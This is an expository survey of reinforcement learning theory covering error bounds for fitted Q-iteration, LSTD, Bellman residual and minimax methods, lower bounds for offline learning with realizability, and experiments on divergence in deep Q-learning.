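Munos and Szepesvári add the cost of sampling. Their algorithm uses a simulator. In each round it draws N states from ν, simulates M transitions for every action in each of them, estimates the Bellman image from the averages, and fits a function. After K rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square loss of the greedy policy is at most the sum of four terms:

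- 2γ/(1 − γ)² · √C · d, where d is the inherent Bellman error in the ν-weighted L2 norm. More data and more rounds don't reduce this term.
- A constant times γ^K V_max, which is what remains of the initial error.
- A constant times (D/N · (log N + log(K/δ)))^(1/4), the cost of fitting on N states. D is the pseudo-dimension of F, a measure of how rich the class is. For a linear class it is about the number of features.
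- A constant times (1/M · (log(N|A|) + log(K/δ)))^(1/2), where |A| is the number of actions. This term is the cost of estimating each next-state average from M samples.

The last term arises because the algorithm learns V and so must take a maximum over noisy averages, which is too high on average. Only more samples per action reduce this bias. For a fixed budget of N × M transitions, the two sampling terms balance when N is about M². Their sum then shrinks as the inverse sixth root of the budget, so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

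Using the same samples in every round does little harm. Munos and Szepesvári find that reuse gives a better error bound than fresh samples once the number of rounds, K, is large compared with the richness of the function class. The best K grows like 1/(1 − γ), so reuse becomes more attractive for long horizons.

They also explain why fitted value iteration often behaves well in practice. If rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state, the Bellman image of any function bounded by V_max is smooth, with the same smoothness constant for every such function. A class that approximates all functions this smooth is therefore nearly complete. Letting the class grow slowly with the data drives the loss to zero, as long as the program clips the values, because the smoothness constant grows with their size.

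For Q-functions one transition per sampled pair is enough, and the bound has explicit constants. In a lecture on fitted Q-iteration, Jamieson considers a finite class of |F| functions, n independent transitions, and coverage of every policy by a factor C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss after K rounds is at most

2√C/(1 − γ)² · [ √(20 V_max² ln(2|F|²K/δ)/n) + √(3ε_ν) ] + 2γ^K V_max/(1 − γ)

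The square root appears because ε_ν is the square of the inherent Bellman error. Coverage has to extend to every policy because the proof involves both the optimal policy and the one the algorithm returns, neither of which is known in advance.

For γ = 0.9, C = 10, a million functions, 100 rounds and δ = 0.05, it takes about 29 billion transitions to reduce the sampling term to 1 out of 10. An inherent Bellman error of 0.001 adds another 1.1. A program may need far less data, so the formula is more useful for showing how the loss scales than for predicting its size.

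Discounting keeps the inherent-error term from growing with K. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) studies undiscounted problems, where the goal is a high average reward per step. There the inherent-error term is multiplied by K, and K must grow like 1/ε to bring the rest of the loss below ε. When K is chosen to balance the two, the guaranteed loss falls only with the square root of the inherent error, so a function class that fits 100 times better improves the guarantee tenfold.

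### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, the coverage coefficient is no longer useful. A greedy policy picks one exact action in each state, and random exploration with, say, Gaussian noise has zero probability of picking that action. Every density ratio is therefore infinite, however much the agent explores.

In 2007 Antos, Munos and Szepesvári proved what they believed was the first finite-time bound for value-based learning with continuous states and actions. They replaced the exact maximum with a search over a limited set of policies. Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, keep the exact maximum and get much faster rates by smoothing inside the proof. Instead of asking how large the misfit is at the greedy action, they average it over all actions within a distance σ. For d-dimensional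 actions, this makes the coverage coefficient finite, of order σ^(−d). The price is the amount by which the misfit can vary over the window, at most Lσ if it changes at a rate of at most L. If the misfit on the data is a, the total is of order

σ^(−d/2) a + Lσ

The best σ is proportional to a^(2/(d+2)). Since a falls like n^(−1/2) for n transitions, the loss falls like n^(−1/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. Haußmann and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve this exponent in general. If the misfits also have slopes that change gradually with the action, the exponent improves to 2/(d + 4). The difference from the earlier rate is large:

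| Setting | Rate for n transitions | Data needed to halve the loss, d = 1 | Data needed to halve the loss, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 4 times |
| Continuous, Antos and colleagues | n^(−1/(4(d+1))) | 256 times | 268 million times |
| Continuous, Haußmann and colleagues | n^(−1/(d+2)) | 8 times | 256 times |
| The same, with gradually changing slopes | n^(−2/(d+4)) | 5.7 times | 32 times |

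These rates for continuous actions assume a complete class, data that cover all states and actions with some minimum density, and transitions with enough randomness. If the transitions are deterministic, the proof must also smooth over states, which adds the state dimension to the action dimension in the exponent. With four state dimensions and one action dimension, halving the loss then takes 128 times as much data.

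Complete linear classes avoid the dependence on dimension. Suppose every feature vector has length at most κ, and the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E_ν[φφᵀ] is λ₀ > 0. A misfit w·φ is then at most κ|w| anywhere, and its L2 norm on the data is at least √λ₀ |w|. The largest misfit, even at actions missing from the data, is therefore at most κ/√λ₀ times that L2 norm.

The theorem also holds when the agent collects each round's data with its current policy plus exploration. The target function is fixed once the round begins, so the regression is an ordinary one with noisy labels. But each transition may be used in only one regression, so the result doesn't cover a replay buffer, which reuses old transitions.

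Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, extend the analysis to actions that are whole curves, such as the path of a robot arm or the intensity profile of a radiation beam. Their algorithm clips each fit and looks for a policy that scores well but chooses smooth curves. Curves have infinitely many dimensions, and no density exists for them, so in place of a density ratio they require the misfit at the policy's curves to be at most a constant times a power of the misfit on the data.

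In the two-state example, the power is 8/9. Each logged curve is a random mixture of basic patterns, with smaller amplitudes for finer patterns. A misfit that responds only to the j-th pattern has a size of about j^(−9/4) on the data and j^(−2) at the policy's curves. The second size divided by the first grows without limit as j increases, so no finite coefficient C can bound it. But j^(−2) is the 8/9 power of j^(−9/4), so a small misfit on the data still implies a small one where the policy acts. This holds even though every curve the policy can choose lies a fixed distance away from all the logged ones. The loss falls like n^(−2/9), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 23 times the data.

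## Can a method find the value function without the closure condition?

Although fitted iteration fails on Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, the data fully determine the true values, and other methods find them from the same transitions. In some harder problems, no method can choose a good policy from a reasonable amount of data, even though the function class contains the true values and the data cover every state that a policy can reach.

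### Solving the projected equation directly

When fitted iteration converges, its limit solves the projected equation f = ΠTf. For a fixed policy and a linear class this is a system of linear equations, so a program can solve it without iterating. With the matrices Σ and C and the vector b from the convergence test, the system is

(Σ − γC) θ = b

This method is least-squares temporal differences, or LSTD. In the two-state example with equal weights, Σ − γC is 2.5 − 3γ and b is zero, so the solution is w = 0 at every discount factor except 5/6, where Σ − γC is also zero and every w is a solution. With rewards of −9 and 1 and γ = 0.95, where fitted iteration diverges, LSTD gives the correct w = 10.

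Under realizability the true weights always solve the system, so they are the only solution if the matrix is invertible. Jiang and Xie show that with finite data the error in θ is at most the sampling error in the matrix and in b, divided by the smallest singular value of Σ − γC. Dividing by a small singular value can make the error large. For example, if every reward carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the program has 1,000 transitions, the error in w is about 0.14 at γ = 0.95, but 2.5 at γ = 0.84, where the coefficient is only −0.02.

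A small violation of realizability can cause a similar error. Let γ = 0.84 and the true values be 10.4 and 20 instead of 10 and 20. The best fit in the class has w = 10.08, but LSTD returns w = 0.

If the data follow the policy's stationary distribution, the singular value has a positive lower bound that depends on 1 − γ. Outside that case, Jiang and Xie find the singular value hard to interpret. Rescaling the features changes it, and duplicating a feature makes it zero. LSTD also doesn't carry over directly to the best-action operator, whose projected equation is nonlinear and can have several solutions or none.

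Gradient temporal-difference methods reach the LSTD solution by updating on one transition at a time. They use stochastic gradient descent to minimise the projected error ‖f − ΠTf‖²_ν, which is 2.5(1 − 1.2γ)²w² in the two-state example. The gradient is a product of averages, and a single transition can't give an unbiased estimate of that product, so the methods learn a second set of weights that tracks one of the averages. At γ = 0.95, a TD(0) step of size α on these data raises w by 0.35αw on average. A gradient step lowers it by 0.049αw once the second set of weights has caught up. The gradient method is stable but slow, and at γ = 5/6 its gradient is zero for every w.

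### Minimising the Bellman residual

One can also drop the projection and look for the f in F that comes closest to satisfying f = Tf. Residual minimisation does this by minimising ‖f − Tf‖²_ν over F, where f − Tf is the Bellman residual. The objective stays fixed, so there are no targets that change between iterations.

In the two-state example the objective is

½ [ (1 − 2γ)² + 4(1 − γ)² ] w²

The bracket is positive for every γ, including 5/6, so the minimum is always w = 0. Residual minimisation also works better when the class can't quite represent the true value function. For example, with true values of 10.4 and 20 at γ = 0.84, it returns w = 9.52.

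The difficulty is estimating the objective from data. The obvious estimate is the average of

( f(s, a) − r − γ max_{a′} f(s′, a′) )²

over the recorded transitions. If rewards are deterministic, Chen and Jiang show that its expected value is

‖f − Tf‖²_ν + γ² E_ν[ Var( max_{a′} f(s′, a′) | s, a ) ]

The extra term is the noise in the targets, which now depends on the candidate f because the targets are also computed from f. The estimate is therefore biased toward functions whose next-state values vary little.

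For example, let a state S lead with equal probability to G or H, with no reward. G pays 10 and ends the process, and H pays 20 and ends it. At γ = 0.9 the value of S is 13.5. Let F contain the functions that give S the value 13.5, G the value 15 − 5u and H the value 15 + 5u, so u = 1 is exactly right. With a third of the data from each state, the expected sampled loss is

( 20.25u² + 50(1 − u)² ) / 3

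The first term comes entirely from noise at S. The minimum is at u = 0.71, so even with infinite data the program assigns G a value of 11.4 and H a value of 18.6. If 80% of the data come from S, these values become 13.8 and 16.2. This function class is complete, and fitted iteration would find u = 1 in a single round.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the same bias appears when a soft maximum replaces the maximum. In 1995, Leemon Baird proposed removing the bias by drawing two next states independently from the same state and action, computing the difference with each, and multiplying the two results. Because the draws are independent, the product has the right average. The need for two samples gives the problem its name, double sampling. Baird's remedy requires a simulator that can restart from any state, and *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual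 Minimization* (2025) notes that one cannot build such a simulator from logged data. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the problem disappears.

### A second function class

With a single next state per transition, a program can estimate the noise and subtract it. The noise is the error that remains after predicting the target as well as possible, and the best predictor is Tf. In 2008 Antos, Szepesvári and Munos therefore introduced a second function class, G, to search for that predictor. Write L(g; f) for the mean squared difference between g(s, a) and the target computed from f. Their method solves

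min over f in F of max over g in G of [ L(f; f) − L(g; f) ]

In the example with states G and H, using F itself as the second class removes the term 20.25u² and moves the minimum to u = 1.

The subtraction is exact only if the second class, G, contains Tf for every f in F. If G is F itself, this condition is Bellman completeness. In the two-state example, F is not complete. At γ = 5/6, the true squared residual of (w, 2w) is 0.28w², but the estimate with G = F is zero for every w. Jiang and Xie note that for linear classes, the minimax method with G = F has the same solution as LSTD.

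The closure condition has thus moved to the second class, where it is somewhat easier to meet. The Bellman images in the two-state example are multiples of (1, 1). If G consists of those multiples, the estimate is exact and the minimax method finds w = 0, even though F is still incomplete. Enlarging G never breaks the condition, because G doesn't have to contain the images of its own members. (A larger G does need more data.)

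The choice of G matters for the best-action operator too. In the one-state problem with rewards of −9 and 1, the fitted update has fixed points at w = 10 and w = −3.26. With G = F, both have an estimated residual of zero, so the minimax method can't distinguish them. If G is a table, the squared residual is 49 at w = −3.26 and zero only at the correct answer, w = 10. When both rewards are 1, fitted iteration has no fixed point. The minimax method with G = F doesn't diverge there, but it returns w = 0 although the true values are both 20.

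Other versions place the requirement slightly differently. By Fenchel duality, half the squared residual equals the maximum over g of

E_ν[ g(s, a) (f(s, a) − r − γ max_{a′} f(s′, a′)) − ½ g(s, a)² ]

The maximising g is the residual f − Tf, so G must contain the residuals instead of the images Tf. In 2023, Andrea Zanette relaxed the condition by allowing a multiplicative error β, where β = 0 gives exact completeness.

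These methods also require solving a minimax problem, which is hard when both classes are neural networks. Jiang and Xie report that practical versions of such algorithms often go back to temporal-difference updates and lose the guarantee. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) keeps the minimax form and mixes the residuals of one and two Bellman updates. With weight α on two updates, the combined operator has a contraction factor of (1 − α)γ + αγ², or 0.926 at γ = 0.95 and α = ½. Estimating the two-step part from off-policy data requires products of importance weights, which add variance.

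### Testing with weights instead of squares

For a fixed policy, a method can avoid the square by using the average residual over the states and actions that the policy visits. Dividing this average by 1 − γ gives the error in the policy's estimated value. In the two-state example at γ = 0.95, an agent that starts in x₁ spends 5% of its discounted time there and 95% in x₂. The residuals in the two states are −0.9w and 0.1w, so their weighted average is 0.05w, and dividing by 0.05 gives w. This equals the error, since the estimate at x₁ is w and the true value is 0.

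A plain average needs no second sample, because noise in the next state cancels out. But the data follow a different distribution, so the program must reweight them by the density ratio. Since the ratio is unknown, marginalised importance sampling methods take a class W of candidate weights and choose the f in F that minimises the worst reweighted average residual over W. Jiang and Xie show that this estimates the policy's value correctly if F contains Q^π and W contains the true ratio. Neither class has to contain any Bellman image. Van der Laan and Kallus's occupancy weighting for fitted evaluation relies on the same two conditions.

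To find a good policy, Zhan and colleagues (2022) need only one function class that contains the optimal value function and another that contains the optimal policy's density ratio, and the data need to cover only that policy. Their guarantee requires data in proportion to 1/ε⁶ for a loss of ε, so halving the loss takes 64 times as much data.

### A lower bound for every method

All these methods need something beyond realizability and ordinary coverage. In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that no sample-efficient method exists when the only assumptions are realizability and bounded coverage of every policy. By their definition, a sample-efficient method needs an amount of data that is polynomial in the effective horizon, the coverage coefficient, the logarithm of the number of functions in F and the inverse of the target loss, and that does not depend on the number of states.

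Early lower bounds did not prove the conjecture because they assumed weaker coverage. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes results in which the data needed grow exponentially even though the data cover every direction of a linear feature space and every policy has a linear value function. Amortila, Jiang and Xie give a two-state example in which even infinite data with this kind of coverage can't identify the optimal policy. In these examples, however, the data miss states or actions that matter.

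Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their problem has only one real decision, made at the start. Action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward. Action 2 leads to one of many intermediate states, drawn at random from a hidden subset that they call planted. A planted state leads with probability α to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise to Y, which gives none. The unplanted states can't be reached from the start. They lead with probability β to Z, which gives a reward of α/β at every step, and otherwise to Y.

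The problem comes in two types. The values in this table assume γ = 0.95, where action 1 is worth 6.77:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X (α) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z (β) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 2 | 4.51 | 9.03 |
| Chance that a random intermediate state leads to X, Z or Y | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |

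The agent should take action 1 in type 1 and action 2 in type 2. The data consist of separate transitions from randomly chosen intermediate states and from every other state except Z. No policy visits any state more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data, so coverage is good. The data don't include the reward in Z, and the last row of the table shows that the overall frequencies of X, Y and Z are the same in both types.

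A program can tell the types apart only if its data include the same intermediate state more than once. A state that has led to X must be planted, so the next visit to it leads to X with probability 1/4 in type 1 and 1/2 in type 2. But among 1,000 visits to a million states, the average number of pairs that share a state is only about 0.5.

Foster and colleagues prove that any method with fewer than about S^(1/3) transitions, for S states, must lose a constant fraction of 1/(1 − γ) on some problem in the family. Their proof covers only up to S^(1/3)/20 transitions, which is 5 for a million states and 500 for a trillion. The bound still rules out a sample-efficient method, because S can grow without limit while everything else stays fixed.

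The function class has two members, f₁ for type 1 and f₂ for type 2. All intermediate states have the same value, whether planted or not, so the class can be defined without knowing the hidden subset. It also contains the value function of every policy, because actions matter only at the start.

The Bellman images do depend on the hidden subset. At γ = 0.95, f₁ gives every intermediate state the value 4.75. In a type 2 problem, its Bellman image is 9.5 at planted states and 3.17 at unplanted ones, and these values average exactly 4.75 over the data. So f₁ solves the projected equation even when it is the wrong function. The LSTD matrix built from f₁ and f₂ is singular, and the minimax method with G = F gives both functions a score of zero. A second class that contained the images would need a function for every possible planted subset. With 1,000 intermediate states, half of them planted,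 there are about 10²⁹⁹ subsets.

In the first construction, the data include unplanted states that no policy reaches, so Foster and colleagues add a version in which the data come from a mixture of policies. This version stacks the hidden subsets in layers, so that unplanted states in one layer lead to planted states in the next, and Z is reachable but exponentially rare. The amount of data needed then grows either with the number of states, or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

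### What the lower bound does not rule out

The construction blocks every method that relies on realizability and coverage alone. Each known way round it adds an assumption that the hard problem violates:

| Added assumption | Why the hard problem lacks it |
|---|---|
| F is complete, or a second class contains the Bellman images | The class would need a function for every planted subset |
| A class contains the density ratios | The ratios also depend on the planted subset |
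| A class of models contains the true transition probabilities | There are as many models as planted subsets |
| Transitions are deterministic | Intermediate states lead to random outcomes |
| A simulator gives two next states from the same state | The data give one next state per transition |
| The agent can try out policies | The data are fixed in advance |
| The data cover every state that any recorded state can lead to | Unplanted states lead to Z, which is missing |

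The problem is trivial if the agent can try out policies. By taking action 2 repeatedly, it would soon learn how often that action leads to X, no matter how many intermediate states there are.

Model-based learning needs no closure condition. Chen and Jiang prove that it is sample-efficient if the class of candidate models contains the true one. A model predicts next states, so its training labels don't depend on any value estimate.

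### The tournament method

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2021) showed, before the lower bound appeared, that realizability is sufficient under stronger coverage. Its algorithm relies on piecewise-constant classes. Fitting with such a class acts as an averager, so Q⋆ is the only fixed point of the fitted update if the class contains it.

Few useful function classes are piecewise constant, but one can build a piecewise-constant class around any two candidate functions f and f′. The construction rounds their values to a grid and puts two state-action pairs in the same group when each rounded function has the same value at both. The class of functions that are constant on each group contains f and f′, up to rounding. If each rounded function takes at most K values, there are at most K² groups, however many states the problem has.

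To score f against f′, the program fits the Bellman image of f with this class and measures how far the result is from f. If f is Q⋆, its score is near zero against every other function, because every class built around Q⋆ contains it. If f is wrong, its score against Q⋆ is high. Scores between two wrong functions may be misleading, but they don't affect Q⋆'s score. So the program scores every pair and returns the function whose worst score is lowest.

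When the class contains only (0, 0) and (1, 2), fitted iteration that starts at (1, 2) stays there. Rounding puts the two states in separate groups, so the fit is exact. At γ = 0.95, the Bellman update maps (1, 2) to (1.9, 1.9), so (1, 2) scores 0.64. The correct function, (0, 0), scores zero, so the method selects it.

The tournament requires the data to contain each state s′ with probability at least P(s′|s, a)/C_S for every s and a, and each action in a state with probability at least 1/C_A. The first condition restricts the problem as well as the data. If transitions are deterministic, every state that some action leads to must have probability at least 1/C_S, so there can be at most C_S such states. But in problems with low-rank transitions, suitable data exist however many states there are.

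The hard problem shows why ordinary coverage isn't enough. The class built around f₁ and f₂ puts all intermediate states in one group, so the fitted update treats them as a single average state, which leads to Z with probability 3/8. In this altered problem, an agent that takes action 2 does reach Z, and the data contain nothing about Z.

With C = C_S C_A, Xie and Jiang's guarantee needs about

C² ln(|F|/δ) / ( ε⁴ (1 − γ)⁸ )

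transitions for a loss of ε times the largest possible value, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ε takes 16 times as much data, because finer rounding creates more groups and each group needs enough data. With γ = 0.9, C = 10 and ε = 0.1, the proof allows for up to 2.6 billion groups. A million candidate functions would also require about a trillion comparisons.

The method is more practical for choosing among a few value functions that other programs have learned. Jiang and Xie point out that standard methods can't do this even with two candidates, one of them correct, because they need a second function class that contains the candidates' Bellman images. They also describe a simpler 2025 tournament that selects Q^π using LSTD instead of piecewise-constant fitting.

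### Whole trajectories and other recent results

Foster and colleagues left open whether recording complete trajectories, instead of separate transitions, would avoid their lower bound. Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, show that this does not help in general when evaluating a policy. The data needed can still grow exponentially with the horizon if the function class is assumed only to contain that policy's value function.

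Trajectories do help if a linear class contains the value function of every policy. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) proves that this condition and ordinary coverage are enough to learn a good policy from trajectories, and *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) extends the result to evaluation. Such a class needn't be complete, but it becomes complete if the problem is modified to skip states where the choice of action hardly affects the value, which makes the problem a linear Markov decision process. Skipping a state requires knowing what came after it, so single transitions aren't enough.

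In Foster and colleagues' first problem, actions matter only at the start. If we ignore the intermediate states, the choice there is between W and a lottery over X and Y, so trajectories from the start would reveal α directly.

Closure isn't always sufficient either. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) studies data that cover only some policies, and its hard problems use a class of four functions that is Bellman complete.

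*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* corrects an existing value estimate, a more limited goal than learning one from scratch. Its calibration guarantees don't assume completeness, and neither does its bound for refining the estimate with full returns. When the refinement uses bootstrapped targets, the bound again contains an inherent Bellman error.

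## Do neural networks show the same failure?

Most programs that learn values with a neural network run something close to fitted Q-iteration, without occupancy weights or a second function class. The function class is a large network, and a frozen copy of it, the target network, computes the targets. In experiments, the estimates have rarely grown without limit, but they have often grown far beyond any possible value. Linear fits on features from trained networks have failed in much the same way as the two-state example.

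### What a frozen target fixes

If the target network stays frozen long enough for each regression to finish, training becomes fitted iteration. Of the two classic examples of divergence, Baird's should then converge because its function class is complete, but the two-state example with γ above 5/6 should still diverge, only more slowly.

In their paper on target networks and truncation, Chen and colleagues confirmed both predictions. Baird's original problem has seven states, two actions and 14 independent features, as many as there are state-action pairs. Ordinary Q-learning diverged on it, and Q-learning with a target network converged. They also used a control version of the two-state problem, in which action 1 leads to state 1 and action 2 leads to state 2 from either state. The four state-action pairs have features 1, 2, 2 and 4, and their rewards are the same four numbers. With uniform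 data, a complete fit gives

θ′ = 1 + 1.2γθ for θ ≥ 0

so θ grows without limit when γ is above 5/6. In their simulations it did so with and without a target network.

Clipping the next-state values stops the growth. At γ = 0.95 no policy can have a return above 80, and with clipping at 80 the iteration settles at θ = 24.9. The clipped estimates are 24.9, 49.8, 49.8 and 80, while the true values are 75.1, 78, 76.1 and 80. Three of the four estimates are far too low, but the optimal action, action 2, still has the higher estimate in both states.

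Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved convergence for linear classes by combining a slowly moving target with projections and a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The penalty changes the weight that the iteration converges to. In the two-state example with rewards of −9 and 1 and γ = 0.95, adding λw² to each regression makes the iteration converge if λ is above 0.35. The limit is −3.5/(λ − 0.35), which is negative for every such λ, while the correct weight is 10. Chen and colleagues object that methods of this kind in effect solve a problem with a smaller discount factor, and don't reach Q⋆ even when the values are stored in a table.

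Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, prove a more general result that covers nonlinear networks and off-policy data, given regularity conditions and a well-tuned interval between target updates. For linear classes, the conditions include a version of the spectral-radius test, which the two-state example fails under some data weightings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* also concludes that target networks steady the updates without changing their fixed point, and that they don't make a linear fit converge if its projected update isn't a contraction.

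### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. For evaluating a fixed policy with a linear function class, removing any one of the three restores convergence. This can mean using a table instead of function approximation, complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets, or data that follow the policy's stationary distribution instead of off-policy data.

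The triad makes divergence possible but not certain. Baird's example has all three ingredients, yet fitted value iteration converges on it when each fit is finished before the targets change. Completeness is therefore a more precise test than the triad for a program with a slowly changing target network. But completeness does not rule out divergence in a program that changes its targets after every gradient step.

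With nonlinear function classes, TD can diverge even on on-policy data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave an example in 1997, and *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (Brandfonbrener and Bruna, 2019) explains its geometry. The example has three states, no rewards and one adjustable parameter. As the parameter changes, the three value estimates trace a spiral around the correct answer, which is zero. On-policy TD updates to a table would circle inwards to zero, but the one-parameter class keeps the estimates on the spiral, and the component of each update along the spiral moves them outwards.

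No one would choose such a class on purpose. We need experiments to find out whether ordinary networks behave like it or like the two-state example.

### Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* reports a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They varied the formula for the target, the number of reward steps before bootstrapping, the size of the network, and how strongly the replay buffer favoured transitions with large errors. This gave 336 settings, each run three times per game, for a total of about 57,000 runs. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. The researchers called any larger estimate soft divergence.

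No run diverged without bound, judging by a check for numerical overflow. The two-state example would have overflowed. At γ = 0.99, each new target multiplies its w by 1.188. The Atari runs with a target network replaced that network about 1,900 times, and that many replacements in the two-state example would multiply w by more than 10¹⁴⁰.

Soft divergence was common, however. It occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning, which has no target network. Many estimates passed a million and later fell back below 100. The rate depended on the setting:

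| What changed | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| One reward step before bootstrapping to ten | 94% | 21% |
| Smallest network to largest | 53% | 67% |
| Uniform replay to strongly prioritised replay | 52% | 77% |

Part of the problem was overestimation, since the maximum over noisy estimates is too high on average. Double Q-learning reduces it by choosing the next action with one network and scoring it with another. About 10% of runs showed soft divergence when the frozen copy did the scoring, compared with 33% when the frozen copy only chose the action and the live network scored it. The frozen copy therefore did more than correct the overestimation.

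With plain Q-learning, larger networks showed soft divergence more often, even though they should come closer to representing every Bellman image. This is probably because plain Q-learning never finishes a fit, and in Baird's example one-step updates diverge even with a complete class. With double Q-learning and a target network, the rate of soft divergence was about 10% at every network size. Soft divergence was associated with lower scores overall, but the two larger sizes produced the best scores.

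Ten-step targets gave steadier values and better play. The update rule does not correct for the older policies that chose the actions in the buffer, so these targets do not fully solve the problem of off-policy data. The runs were also short by Atari standards, at about 20 million frames each.

### Small problems with exact answers

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) isolates the effect of the function class using eight problems small enough to compute Q⋆ exactly, including mazes and a discretised pendulum. In the main test, fitted Q-iteration computed the exact Bellman update at every state-action pair, then fitted a two-layer network to the results, weighting all pairs equally. The network used ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

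A run counted as divergent if its largest Q-value grew to more than ten times the optimal one, which happened in 0.9% of the experiments. When small networks failed, they usually settled on a function much further from Q⋆ than the best fit they could represent. Larger networks reduced this gap, as expected if their function classes are closer to complete.

The experiments also tested a slowly moving target, which replaces the Bellman update T with αT + (1 − α)I, where I leaves the function unchanged. This weakens the contraction by raising its factor from γ to 1 − α + αγ, or from 0.95 to 0.995 for α = 0.1. The full update usually converged fastest and ended with the best result. Only the two smallest networks, with 4 and 16 units per layer, did slightly better with a slow target.

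Theory for linear function classes favours on-policy weights, but broad weightings gave higher returns when updates were exact. With sampled data and a network of 16 units per layer, on-policy weights reached 0.45 of the optimal return and uniform weights reached 0.19, so neither kind of weighting is always better.

An appendix to the same paper argues that a linear fit can't diverge without bound if every state-action pair has positive weight. The two-state example with equal weights contradicts this, because no single bound holds for its fitting error in every round.

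### Features from trained networks

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested the case where a function class contains the right answer but may lack the Bellman images. They trained a network on each of six standard control tasks, using DQN or a related method for continuous actions. They then used the final policy as the one to evaluate and the network's last hidden layer as fixed features. The network's own value estimate is linear in those features, so the class of linear functions of them should come close to containing the policy's value function.

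The data always included a million transitions from the policy itself. Adding data from other policies generally made the estimates worse. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, adding two million random transitions raised the error from 13.9 to 67.8 with LSTD, which solves for the fixed point without iterating. The average true value was about 337.

Fitted iteration sometimes did much worse in another test, where the added million transitions came from one of four weaker policies for each task, making 24 cases. The root mean squared error exceeded 1,000 in nine cases. In 19, it was larger than the difference in value between the evaluated policy and the weaker one, so the estimate was too inaccurate to compare the two reliably. These figures use the regularisation strength that worked best in hindsight, which could not be chosen this way in practice.

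Poor coverage can't explain the errors. At least 30% of the data came from the evaluated policy, so no state-action pair was more than about 3.3 times as frequent under the policy as in the data. Wang and colleagues prove that, without assuming completeness, fitted evaluation is accurate given enough data and low distribution shift. Low shift here means that the average square of any linear function of the features grows by a factor of less than 1/γ² after one step of the policy. At γ = 0.99 this limit is 1.02, which leaves almost no room for data from other policies.

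These experiments show that features good enough for the final value function may not be good enough for the Bellman images that lead to it. The features were frozen, however, and a network that keeps training can change its features to fit each new target, so the results don't show how often such a network would fail.

### Why larger networks may help

The simplest argument for large networks, from Munos and Szepesvári, is that a rich function class is nearly complete when rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state. Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2022) report in *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* that Fan and colleagues gave a bound for sparse ReLU networks in 2020, but that it requires smoothness assumptions and holds only in the limit of many parameters.

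The argument also assumes that training finds the best fit, although the squared error of a network isn't convex in its weights. Gaur and colleagues remove this assumption for two-layer ReLU networks. Each hidden unit is active for some inputs in the dataset and inactive for the others, and for a given pattern its output is linear in its weights. A regression that includes every possible pattern is therefore convex, and its minimum equals that of the original problem if the network has enough units. Listing all the patterns is usually infeasible, so the algorithm draws some at random and solves the smaller convex problem.

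Their bound requires about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) transitions for an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm must draw fresh state-action pairs from a chosen distribution in every round and observe the reward and next state, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow. The analysis also includes the distance from each Bellman image to the closest two-layer network. More rounds, data or optimisation don't reduce this distance, so the closure problem remains unless the network is rich enough.

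*Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies linear classes with more features than the data have distinct state-action pairs. If the feature vectors in the data are linearly independent, such an over-parameterised class can match any targets on the data exactly, so it avoids the compromise between states that causes the two-state divergence. The remaining sources of trouble are unfinished fits and next states whose own transitions the data don't include.

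A target network gives each fit time to finish by holding the regression target fixed for many steps. For the next states, Che and colleagues use a condition much like the one for non-expansive fits. When training starts from zero, the estimate at any next state is a fixed weighted sum of the estimates at the recorded pairs. The method converges if the absolute values of the weights in each sum add up to at most 1 and the target stays frozen for enough steps. With 100 recorded pairs, γ = 0.95 and a regression whose slowest direction closes 1% of the remaining gap per step, about 600 steps is enough by their formula.

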